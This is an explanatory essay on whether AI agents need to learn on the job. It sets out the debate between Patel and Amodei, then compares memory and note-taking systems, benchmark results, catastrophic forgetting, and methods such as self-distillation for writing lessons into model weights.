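Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is based in London, as Kahn reported in January (*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). By September, the company had hired another six senior people (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, whose employer, Sequoia, has invested in the company, describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, with no pretraining, in a world built for that purpose.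 In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, Silver included simulated experience among the sources of the next big advance, according to *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay on his views.

This direction is slightly surprising, because Silver and Sutton wrote that earlier agents trained in simulators never made the leap to open-ended problems in the real world. But simulation is much faster. They point out that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and suggest that waiting for real results may act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. A company that wants a hundred million attempts has good reason to look for a setting that avoids this wait.

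Both companies are consistent with the argument in the 2025 paper. An agent can generate better data as it improves, and receive a measured reward, without any contact with customers, as AlphaProof did. The case for deployment also requires that real use teach something valuable that developers can't reproduce beforehand. Sutton's remark about other people's minds suggests a promising candidate. A developer can easily put a broken date function into a practice task, but it's much harder to include what a particular customer means by "tidy up the report", or which of her colleagues will object when the agent does it.

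## Does a capable worker have to learn on the job?

On-the-job learning means getting better at a particular job by doing it. A new employee, for example, may take months to learn what customers and colleagues want but never spell out. If models also need to learn this way, deployment can teach them things that more training beforehand can't. Deployment experience matters much less if a well-trained model can pick up each job on the first morning by reading and asking questions.

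Dwarkesh Patel argues for the first view in two essays written a year apart. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, leans towards the second.

### Why Patel thinks practice before release isn't enough

Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to clean up transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and to help him write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that it stayed at five. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the results. Its suggestions improved after about four paragraphs, but when the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style. He still hires people for this sort of work because they get better at it.

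Patel doesn't think written instructions can solve the problem. He imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and gives the next beginner notes on what went wrong. No beginner will be able to play Charlie Parker from the notes, however good they become.

In June 2026, Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* turned this complaint into an argument about training. AI companies are betting that RL on millions of automatically scored tasks will produce a model that can handle almost anything. Patel objects that RL needs "grindable" tasks, which many copies of a model can attempt in parallel, in a simulator that developers can reset and replay exactly. Fixing a bug is grindable because a thousand agents can each have an identical copy of the code. DeepSeek's method of comparing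 a group of attempts at one task depends on being able to repeat the task this way.

It's hard to learn to win elections through repeated practice. The result is easy to check, but it takes months to arrive, and the losing candidate can't rerun the campaign with a different slogan to see whether the slogan was the problem. Patel says much the same about building a company or winning court cases. In these fields, useful information comes in small amounts from real events, so a learner has to get a lot out of each one. Patel roughly estimates that models in training are a million times worse at this than people.

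Practice on grindable tasks might still produce skills that carry over to elections. Patel asks whether a model trained this way could have advised Lyndon Johnson better than his own judgement did in the 1948 Senate race in Texas, and calls it an open empirical question. As a reason for doubt, he cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when users give it long ones, which he takes as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. But Amodei was explaining a technical mismatch in context length, which is weak evidence about whether practice at coding helps with politics. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

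Patel argues that even if the skills do carry over, and a model learns a company's affairs superbly within one long session, most of this would be wasted unless the model's weights were updated with what it learned. He says that a store of context that grows with every user takes up too much memory, and that people learn by keeping a few insights and forgetting the rest, not by keeping transcripts of each working day. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has done endless case studies but never an internship.

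Getting lessons into the weights again requires enough data. Cursor's autocomplete model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from all of them, which is what edits programmers accept. One company's way of working provides far fewer examples. Patel thinks self-distillation could help, in which a model learns to do without its notes what it does with them. More speculatively, a model could build a simulation of the job and practise in it repeatedly. He calls this "dreaming", by which he means changing the weights, not having the model write notes for itself. He cites EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Because of this practice, it would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play each, but an office is much harder to simulate.

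Patel imagines how learning from deployment might work at the end of 2027. An agent works alongside a user for a week, the user gives it a thumbs up, and the base model absorbs what the agent learned, so every other user benefits. In a 2025 essay, he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as well as people do by 2032, which might suggest a later date, but he also expected a "broken early version" to come first.

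### Coding and computer use

Patel's main evidence is that AI has advanced much faster at coding than at computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen. Both are easy to check, by seeing whether the tests pass or whether the parcel has been ordered. Patel thinks an underrated reason for the gap is grindability, or how easily a task can be practised many times over. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. A developer can build imitations of Gmail and Slack for practice, but this currently takes a lot of labour.

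However, the contrast doesn't isolate grindability, because computer use has other handicaps. Patel himself mentions that pretraining contains little good material on using screens, and that an hour of video takes up as much context as about a million tokens of text. He also expects coding agents to get good enough to build the imitations, after which computer use could improve quickly. That improvement would support his diagnosis, but it would also show that developers can make some ungrindable tasks grindable.

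AI models have improved fairly quickly at using computers. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter, or more than three points a month. But benchmark tasks have to be repeatable for scores to be comparable, so they mostly measure the kind of computer use that models can practise. A model that scores 70% is also far from reliable. If a job consists of ten such tasks and failures are independent, the model has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of completing all ten.

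Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel in 2025 that they expected AI to use computers reliably by the end of 2026. The agent they described would do a person's taxes by searching emails and shopping orders, chasing missing invoices, asking about doubtful expenses and filing the form. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a similar job for his small business by 2028. In February 2026, Amodei still listed reliability at computer use as an obstacle to deployment, and Patel still called progress slow that June. Even a near-perfect benchmark score wouldn't show that the forecast had come true, because the tax job takes days and depends on other people answering their emails.

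### The case for a quick learner

Amodei compares RL today with the early days of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of texts, mostly fiction, and getting better at those didn't help much with other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. For example, given the sizes and prices of some houses, it could roughly continue the pattern, although it had never seen that exact problem. RL began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, so Amodei expects it to generalise too. If it does, an environment that imitates Slack is useful mainly because it adds to the variety from which a model learns to handle software it has never seen.

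Poor data efficiency in training would then matter much less. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so how quickly the model learns within a session matters more. Before it starts work, a model can take in a million tokens, which Amodei estimates would take a person days or weeks to read.

Patel asked Amodei when an AI would be as useful as a video editor with six months' experience on the podcast. Amodei said the AI would do research instead of slowly gaining experience. It would look at the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read viewers' reactions on Twitter, and question Patel and his staff. He guessed, at roughly even odds, that this was one to three years away.

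Amodei also thinks coding agents show that on-the-job learning is less important than it seems. He says that lacking a year's experience at the company is not one of the main complaints people have about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that a codebase is a kind of written memory that few other jobs have. Amodei answered that if reading the codebase replaces six months of getting to know it, then context was enough. Both points seem right, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of a job people have written down or could write down.

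Even in coding, the reading wastes time and tokens, though it doesn't prevent an agent from finishing the work. Snorkel AI, a data company, describes coding agents exploring the entire codebase afresh in every session, while a person stops doing so after one or two tasks.

According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", but he didn't say what the evidence was. In February he told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and that models could bring in trillions of dollars without it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more dismissive of continual learning. He thinks scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

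Patel expects far less from models that can't learn on the job. He thought that if progress had stopped in mid-2025, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment. Bricken thought companies could automate nearly all of it within five years, simply by collecting data on each task.

### Could good notes be enough?

The context window can't hold six months of work in full. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay arguing that models can learn jobs without new weights, uses the hypothetical example of an agent that does ten tasks a day and takes in 500,000 tokens on each. Six months of daily work would come to about 900 million tokens, compared with the one million the essay assumes a context window can hold.

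Its solution is for the agent to write short memories and detailed documentation after each task. The agent always sees the memories, such as "this company prefers German", and looks up the documentation when needed. If each of ten daily tasks adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the agent accumulates 10,000 a day. With half the context window reserved for the current task, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. If the agent needed only 1,000 new tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

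Current models aren't very good at writing useful notes, which requires working out what they know that a fresh copy wouldn't. The essay suggests training this skill directly. A model would do a task and write notes, and fresh copies would then use the notes on both similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would combine all the scores and subtract a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. This is a sketch that its author hadn't tested.

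Patel says that when Claude Code summarises a long session to save space, it often goes on to undo an optimisation that the two of them had worked hard to find, because the summary leaves out the reason for it. Better notes would fix that, but they wouldn't teach someone to play the saxophone. An editor's sense that a pause has gone on too long may be closer to that kind of skill than to knowing why an optimisation is there. But an agent doesn't have to turn that sense into rules. It could keep fifty examples of good and bad cuts and learn from them in context each morning.

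The essay also concedes that notes give a model information, but the model's ability to use that information improves only when the next model arrives. So notes might be enough for a competent worker but do little to make deployment a scaling axis. Patel hopes that will come from updating the weights, which could let lessons from one person's work make the model better for everyone.

### Sutskever, Tworek and Greenblatt

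Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his view that the years of scaling are giving way to another age of research. Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, describes the system he has in mind as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which can learn an enormous amount but doesn't start out knowing everything. It would then go out and work widely. Patel titled one chapter of the interview "SSI's model will learn from deployment". On this view, learning on the job is part of how the developer makes a capable worker. Safe Superintelligence has disclosed very little about its work, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to building such a system.

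Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3, then left to work on models that can learn from failure. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he thinks models lack a good way to update their knowledge when they fail. He wouldn't call a model artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless it could get itself unstuck. But a model wouldn't need to learn from deployment to get unstuck, only to remember the solution later.

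Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position in a reply to Patel's first essay. He suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much like RL. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also doubted that the lack of on-the-job learning was the main limit on models at the time. They couldn't match software engineers given three hours, and he thought this was usually because they were bad agents or got confused. Coding agents have since improved greatly without learning on the job, which supports his view, at least for coding.

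In another reply, a writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, gave even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems that are superhuman at coding to accelerate the research. If he's right, AI could become very capable without on-the-job learning and then help develop it.

### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. A general model that learned a job the way an employee does would surely count as a solution, but no company had publicly shown one by early December.

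New companies were still selling products to fix the problem. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) describes a lab founded on the premise that the reasoning models companies use don't learn continuously and need repeated guidance, like new employees. The lab sells a separate model that learns how an organisation works and improves the prompts sent to a frontier model. The founders have an obvious interest in saying that the problem remains. The lab's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, blames the way companies design and deploy AI systems more than any basic limit of the architecture, which is closer to Amodei's view than to Patel's.

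In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives cited in the same article, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings. This gap could exist because models can't learn the details of each company, or because big companies are slow to adopt new tools, which is Amodei's explanation for much of the delay.

Some companies do change the weights. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a start-up whose platform collects feedback from a customer's applications and automatically retrains an open model on it. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to train models for contract analysis and company valuation. This is learning from deployment, and it has paying customers, but that doesn't show how much the models improve or for how long. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, another start-up, Engram, wants to train a team's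 knowledge into the weights so that the model knows the company like someone who has worked there for several years.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a more unusual result from November. Researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights graded mathematics problems and let it edit its own weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The researchers, rather than users, supplied the problems.

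Douglas's prediction looks wrong if he meant a general model that keeps learning in its weights, but partly right if better notes and regular retraining for particular customers count. Patel, however, had already dismissed notes as a substitute.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The most direct test would be to give agents the same job for six months and see whether they keep improving. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a similar proposal to plot performance against earlier experience instead of reporting a single score. In the video-editing example, one agent would start afresh every day, a second would keep notes, a third would keep notes and update its weights, and a newly hired person would do the same work. If Amodei is right, the agent with notes should keep up with the person. If Patel is right, it should level off while the person keeps improving. The developer would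 have to keep the starting model fixed, because gains from a new release in the third month could be mistaken for learning.

Existing tests don't settle this question. The first version of Continual Learning Bench compared saved conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories and notepads. AI Engineer points out that it didn't include any methods that update weights. *EdgeBench* followed agents for only 12 hours.

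A quicker test would check how much of a job people can write down. An editor with six months' experience could write out everything she knows, and a model could study her document, look through her past edits and ask her questions for a day. Patel could then compare their cuts without knowing who made which. If he had no preference, that job wouldn't require learning in the weights, at least to match six months' experience.

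Resolving the dispute about transfer would take a different experiment. A developer could train otherwise identical models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 replayable environments, then test them on work that nobody can replay, such as negotiating with real suppliers. Amodei's view implies that scores should rise with the number of environments, while Patel suspects they would rise much less. The results would be noisy and slow to arrive, for the same reasons that such work is hard to train on.

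Developers' spending could provide a clue in the meantime. Patel asked Amodei why companies still build training environments for individual applications if a model that learns on the fly is close. Amodei replied that the companies want variety so that models generalise. If that works, each new application should need less practice than the last. Developers should eventually be able to stop building these environments without their models doing worse on unfamiliar applications.

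## Keeping what was learned in context and in stored memory

An agent with frozen weights can still improve if better information reaches its context. In the test-database example, the agent writes "start the database before running the tests" in a file on Monday, and on Tuesday the software around the model finds the note and adds it to the new request.

### From a finished task to a stored lesson

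Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, automated this process. Their agent starts with an empty memory, receives tasks one at a time and never sees the correct answers. For each task:

1. The software turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses this to find the most similar earlier tasks and retrieves the lessons from them.
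2. It adds those lessons to the model's instructions, and the agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded.
4. The model writes new lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. A success yields a strategy to repeat, and a failure yields a mistake to avoid.
5. The software adds the new lessons to the store.

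They tested the agent on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, and the average number of steps fell from 9.7 to 8.3. The gain was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from open-source software, where the success rate with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 57.4%.

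Learning from failures as well as successes raised the agent's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. The judge was right about only 72.7% of attempts, but its errors did surprisingly little harm. Simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results, perhaps because even a misjudged attempt can yield useful advice.

Ouyang and colleagues call experience stored this way a new "scaling dimension". Their evidence comes from having the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons. On the shopping tasks, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. This shows that spending more compute on each task helps, but not that serving more customers does.

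### The cost of keeping everything

The agent could instead skip the lessons and keep its whole history in context. Patel raises the usual objection that this takes too much memory. A model stores numbers for every token it reads (the "KV cache") so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each word it writes.

Suppose an agent works for 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, and takes in 50,000 tokens an hour. Its history is then 50 million tokens long. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, has 126 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 "keys" and 8 "values", each made up of 128 numbers that take two bytes apiece:

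126 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

At about 516 kilobytes a token, the full history takes up about 26 terabytes. That would fill the memory of more than 300 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Newer designs need far less memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, not counting a local part that stops growing once the text is long enough. The model keeps its cache small partly by sharing stored numbers between layers and keeping them at lower precision. The same 50 million tokens would take up 44.5 gigabytes, about 580 times less, and would fit on a single chip. Long contexts also take less computation than they used to. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the computation for each new token by only about a quarter.

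So storage is no longer a strong objection to keeping one worker's history. But DeepSeek's model accepts at most a million tokens at once, which covers only 20 hours of this work. The plain text of all 1,000 hours would be only about 200 megabytes, so an agent could easily keep it on disk and search it, but it would have difficulty knowing what to look for.

### Summaries, playbooks and procedures

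When the context fills up during a long task, many agents write a summary and continue from it, a process developers call compaction. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that this is much like writing memories, because in both cases the model compresses what it knows for a later copy of itself.

A model that repeatedly compresses its notes can lose much of their information in a single rewrite. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

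Their alternative, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. One call to the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third drafts new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, so the model never rewrites all of it. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email, the average score of a DeepSeek model rose from 42.4% to 56.1% as it worked through the test without seeing any answers. It reached 59.5% when it had first practised on separate training tasks.

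An agent can also store procedures, such as a working script or the sequence of clicks that issues a refund. A procedure saves more work than general advice when the same job comes up again, but it may not suit a different job. Ouyang and colleagues compared their method, ReasoningBank, with one that stores successful routines. The routines raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall success rate on WebArena from 40.5% to 44.1%. But on the 29 tasks that involved several websites, the agent solved one with the routines, three with no memory and four with ReasoningBank. These counts are so small that they are only weak evidence of a problem with stored routines.

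Products already use simple versions of these ideas. Claude Code gives each new agent a text file called CLAUDE.md. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes keeping this file short and using it to point to much longer documentation, which the agent can search when needed. Like the company handbook, the file counts as learning from deployment only when the agent adds to it.

### Does a memory system beat a plain history?

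Many memory benchmarks test whether an agent can recall old conversations, but not whether it gets better at its work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement directly. It has six sequences of 12 to 120 related problems each. The problems in a sequence share a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only by working on them.

In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels. For example, the column showing whether a purchase was verified is called "vrf". The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer. An agent that remembers the labels needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

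Each system also does the same problems with its memory wiped before each one. The benchmark then calculates how much of the possible improvement came from experience:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On the database questions, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it. The maximum is 1, so it gained 0.346 of a possible 0.795, or about 44%. Measuring gain this way avoids crediting a strong model for what it could already do.

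Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history in context had the highest average gain across all six sequences, 25.4%. But a fair comparison of memory systems has to use the same model throughout, so the table compares them on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The results come from the June 2026 paper and from the live leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

| What GPT-5.4 used | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
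|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short memories | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex, a coding agent that summarises long histories | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that a plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. In this comparison it did outperform the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it in the paper and is slightly ahead on the leaderboard. The margins of error are wide (about 9 points for the history and 6 for Mem0), so the two are effectively tied on gain, though the plain history had the higher overall score.

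The better choice also depended on the task. The agent gained more from Mem0 than from the history when fixing a series of bugs in one codebase. It gained nearly twice as much from the history as from Mem0 when it had to keep track of radio transmitters that went silent for long periods. That may be because Mem0 retrieved only ten memories at a time, while there were 13 channels to remember.

These sequences are short, which favours keeping the history. In a job lasting 1,000 hours, the agent would have to discard or compress most of it, so the benchmark doesn't show that a plain history is enough for long deployments. The leaderboard also has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so it probably understates what current systems can do.

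Asawa and colleagues test whether lessons carry over when the work changes by looking separately at the first problem after each change in conditions. GPT-5.4 with a plain history gained almost nothing from earlier experience on these problems, and the same was true of ACE. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most, although it adapted less well to new information afterwards. Notes may therefore have an advantage that doesn't show up in the average gain.

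Tencent's CL-bench, a different benchmark with nearly the same name, tests whether a model can apply new rules, procedures or data supplied in its context. A model could do well on it and still retain none of that information after the session ends.

Other benchmarks use longer or more realistic work. On the *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments. Agents kept their notes throughout, but the exam didn't include runs of the same agents with their notes wiped before each task, so its results don't show how much the notes contributed. The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models and one chance to revise failed work, the program Hermes-Agent completed 28% of assignments on average and OpenClaw completed 17%. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of testing to machine-learning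 research and measures how earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

### How notes go wrong

A wrong lesson can persist and make the agent worse than it would be with no memory. In Continual Learning Bench's poker games, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard forced bet) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 with its notepad. Agents also held on to early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

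The agents also sometimes overreacted to new evidence. One agent forecasting furniture sales decided after one round that it had been too optimistic about a bed frame, so it predicted flat sales for five years. A round later, it decided it had been too pessimistic and predicted growth of about 16% a year.

Good feedback prevents some of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on labelling items in financial documents, where the model had scored 70.7% without notes. Accuracy rose to 76.7% when ACE saw the correct label after each attempt, but fell to 67.3% when it had to judge its own work. Coding agents can often use test results as feedback, but many users will never tell an agent the right answer.

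Even a correct lesson is useless if the agent doesn't find it or doesn't see that it applies. Similarity search can miss a note about a database setting when the user complains only that "the checkout page is slow". In a sequence of medical studies, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. Data from earlier studies would have helped with 28 of them, but the agent decided that those groups belonged to some other study, gave them all the same estimate, and scored 0.005. The opposite mistake is to use a note where it doesn't apply. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

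Some notes describe a skill without giving the agent the ability to use it, like the notes given to beginners in Patel's saxophone example. A weaker model should therefore get less out of the same notes, and results from *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) are consistent with this. The paper's method still lost performance when a weak model used notes developed with a strong one, though 4–7% less than earlier methods. Distilling notes into the weights is one proposed solution.

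### Reading, correcting and deleting notes

The main practical advantage of notes is that people can read and edit them. If the company replaces its test database, an employee can find the old instruction and delete it, and the agent's behaviour changes in the next session. Zhang and colleagues suggest deleting notes would also help developers comply with privacy laws that give people a right to have their data erased. Developers can't remove one customer's details from a model's weights in the same way.

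That advantage depends on how the agent keeps its notes. Deleting a separate entry is easy, but a summary may combine one customer's information with lessons from many others, and someone would have to find every trace of that information to delete it. People also have to read the notes to catch mistakes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* uses 10,000 tokens a day as a high estimate. At that rate, a single agent would produce more than a short novel's worth of notes every two weeks, and few companies would check all of that by hand.

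## Writing what was learned into the weights

If the lesson about the test database were in the model's weights, the agent would start the database without having to find a note. Training might also teach skills that are hard to describe in a note. But the same weights hold everything else the model can do, so teaching it one thing can make it worse at another.

### How a network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. It can happen even in a model with two weights, such as one that predicts the price of a café order by adding a weight for coffee to a weight for cake. Suppose this model first trains on orders of one coffee and one cake, which cost €5, and settles on €2.50 for each. It then trains on orders of one coffee alone, which cost €4. The coffee weight rises to €4, the cake weight stays at €2.50, and the model now prices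 the original order at €6.50.

The model could have fit both tasks perfectly with a coffee weight of 4 and a cake weight of 1. It forgot the first task because nothing in the second round of training penalised mistakes on it. A language model shares its weights among far more tasks, and a developer can't check all of them after every update.

A related problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that keeps training becomes less able to learn new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a shallow network would. Resetting a few little-used units to random values during training kept the networks learning. A model that updates every day for years could also lose plasticity, but the language-model experiments described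 below are probably too short to reveal it.

### Ways to limit the damage

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the café model trains alternately on the two kinds of order, it reaches the correct weights of 4 and 1. All the weights can change, and the old examples supply the missing signal. But a language model has too many old abilities to replay examples of them all, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not have the original data. The company can use the model to generate practice examples instead.

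An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the original ones fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a *B* of 4,096 by 16 and an *A* of 16 by 4,096, the adapter holds about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while it's in use, it can harm what the model already did correctly as much as changing the original weights would.

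A sparse update changes only a small fraction of the existing weights, in the hope that different tasks will use different ones. This can still fail, as in the café example, where changing one weight was enough to spoil the first task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for what determines how much a model forgets and found that neither the sparsity nor the size of the update predicted it consistently.

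Test-time training updates a model's weights using the input it has been given, just before it answers. If a puzzle comes with three solved examples, the model can train briefly on those and then attempt the unsolved one. Keeping the update afterwards carries the same risk of forgetting as other training, and discarding it removes that risk.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues found a better predictor by comparing RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from another source. They trained a 3-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions for each task with different settings, then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and coding. Among versions that did equally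 well on the new task, those trained with RL had kept nearly all their old abilities, while the supervised ones had lost a lot, especially after training on mathematics.

The explanation starts from the fact that there are usually many ways to do a task well. In a toy example, a small network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and it could answer with any even digit for an even image or any odd digit for an odd one. The network might already favour the answer "4" when shown a 4, and RL would reward that answer. Supervised data might instead label every even digit "0", which would require a much bigger change in the network's behaviour for the same score.

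KL divergence was the measure of change that predicted forgetting. It compares the probabilities the old and new models give to possible answers on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy version and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then chose supervised answers that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and training on them caused even less forgetting than RL. RL therefore does well because it trains on-policy, on answers the model already found fairly likely, rather than because it has any special protection against forgetting.

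This is useful for updating a deployed model, because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task without testing every old ability. But each model in the study learned only one new task, so the results don't show what happens when a model learns many in sequence. Staying close to the old model also makes it harder to learn things the old model would rarely do. If a company's test command is "make banana", the agent will practically never try it, so RL has nothing to reward, and any method that does teach it has to change the model's behaviour substantially.

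### Training a model to do without its notes

Self-distillation can teach a lesson like that while still using the model's own attempts. Two copies of the model take part. The teacher has the note in its context and the student doesn't. The student writes a response, and at every token the system compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. Training changes the student's weights to shrink the difference:

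*L*(θ) = average of (1/|*y*|) Σₜ KL( πθ(· | *x*, *y*<*t*) ‖ πteacher(· | *e*, *x*, *y*<*t*) )

Here *x* is the request, *e* is the note, *y* is the student's response, |*y*| is its length in tokens, and *y*<*t* is the part of it before token *t*. The average is over requests, notes and responses. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when the probabilities *p* and *q* match.

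Suppose a user asks the agent to run the tests, and each possible action is a single token. The teacher has the note in its context, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to starting the database first and 0.1 to running the tests straight away. The student, without the note, assigns 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence is 1.36. Once training has moved the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, and the agent usually starts the database first even without the note.

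The training signal comes entirely from the note, so nobody has to score the response. This signal is much more informative than a reward because the student gets a correction at every token instead of one number at the end. The danger is that a wrong note trains a wrong habit, which is harder to remove than a line in a file.

### Online Experiential Learning

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, built a full learning loop at Microsoft Research around this objective. It works as follows:

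1. The model does its work, and the user's side logs the traces.
2. On the developer's side, the model reads the traces one after another and adds general lessons to a growing list. It never sees a score or a correct answer, only what the environment reported back.
3. The system takes further traces and cuts each one off just before every action the model took. From each of these points, the student writes the next action without the lessons, and a frozen teacher with the lessons corrects it.
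4. The updated model goes back to work, and the cycle starts again.

Nobody carries out the student's new action in the third step, so the developer needs only the trace, not a copy of the customer's computer. This partly answers Patel's objection that most real work can't be reset and replayed.

Dong and colleagues tested the loop on two text games with the rules removed, so the model had to work them out. In Frozen Lake, the model had to cross a 3-by-3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban it had to push a box to a target on a 6-by-6 grid. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

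| Model and game | No experience | Lessons in context | Lessons trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| 4 billion weights, Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

The success rate levelled off as the list of lessons filled the context, much as it did when Yin and colleagues let notes accumulate. Training the lessons into the weights freed the context, and the next round began with a higher success rate. By the third round on Frozen Lake, the small model's responses were also about 30% shorter.

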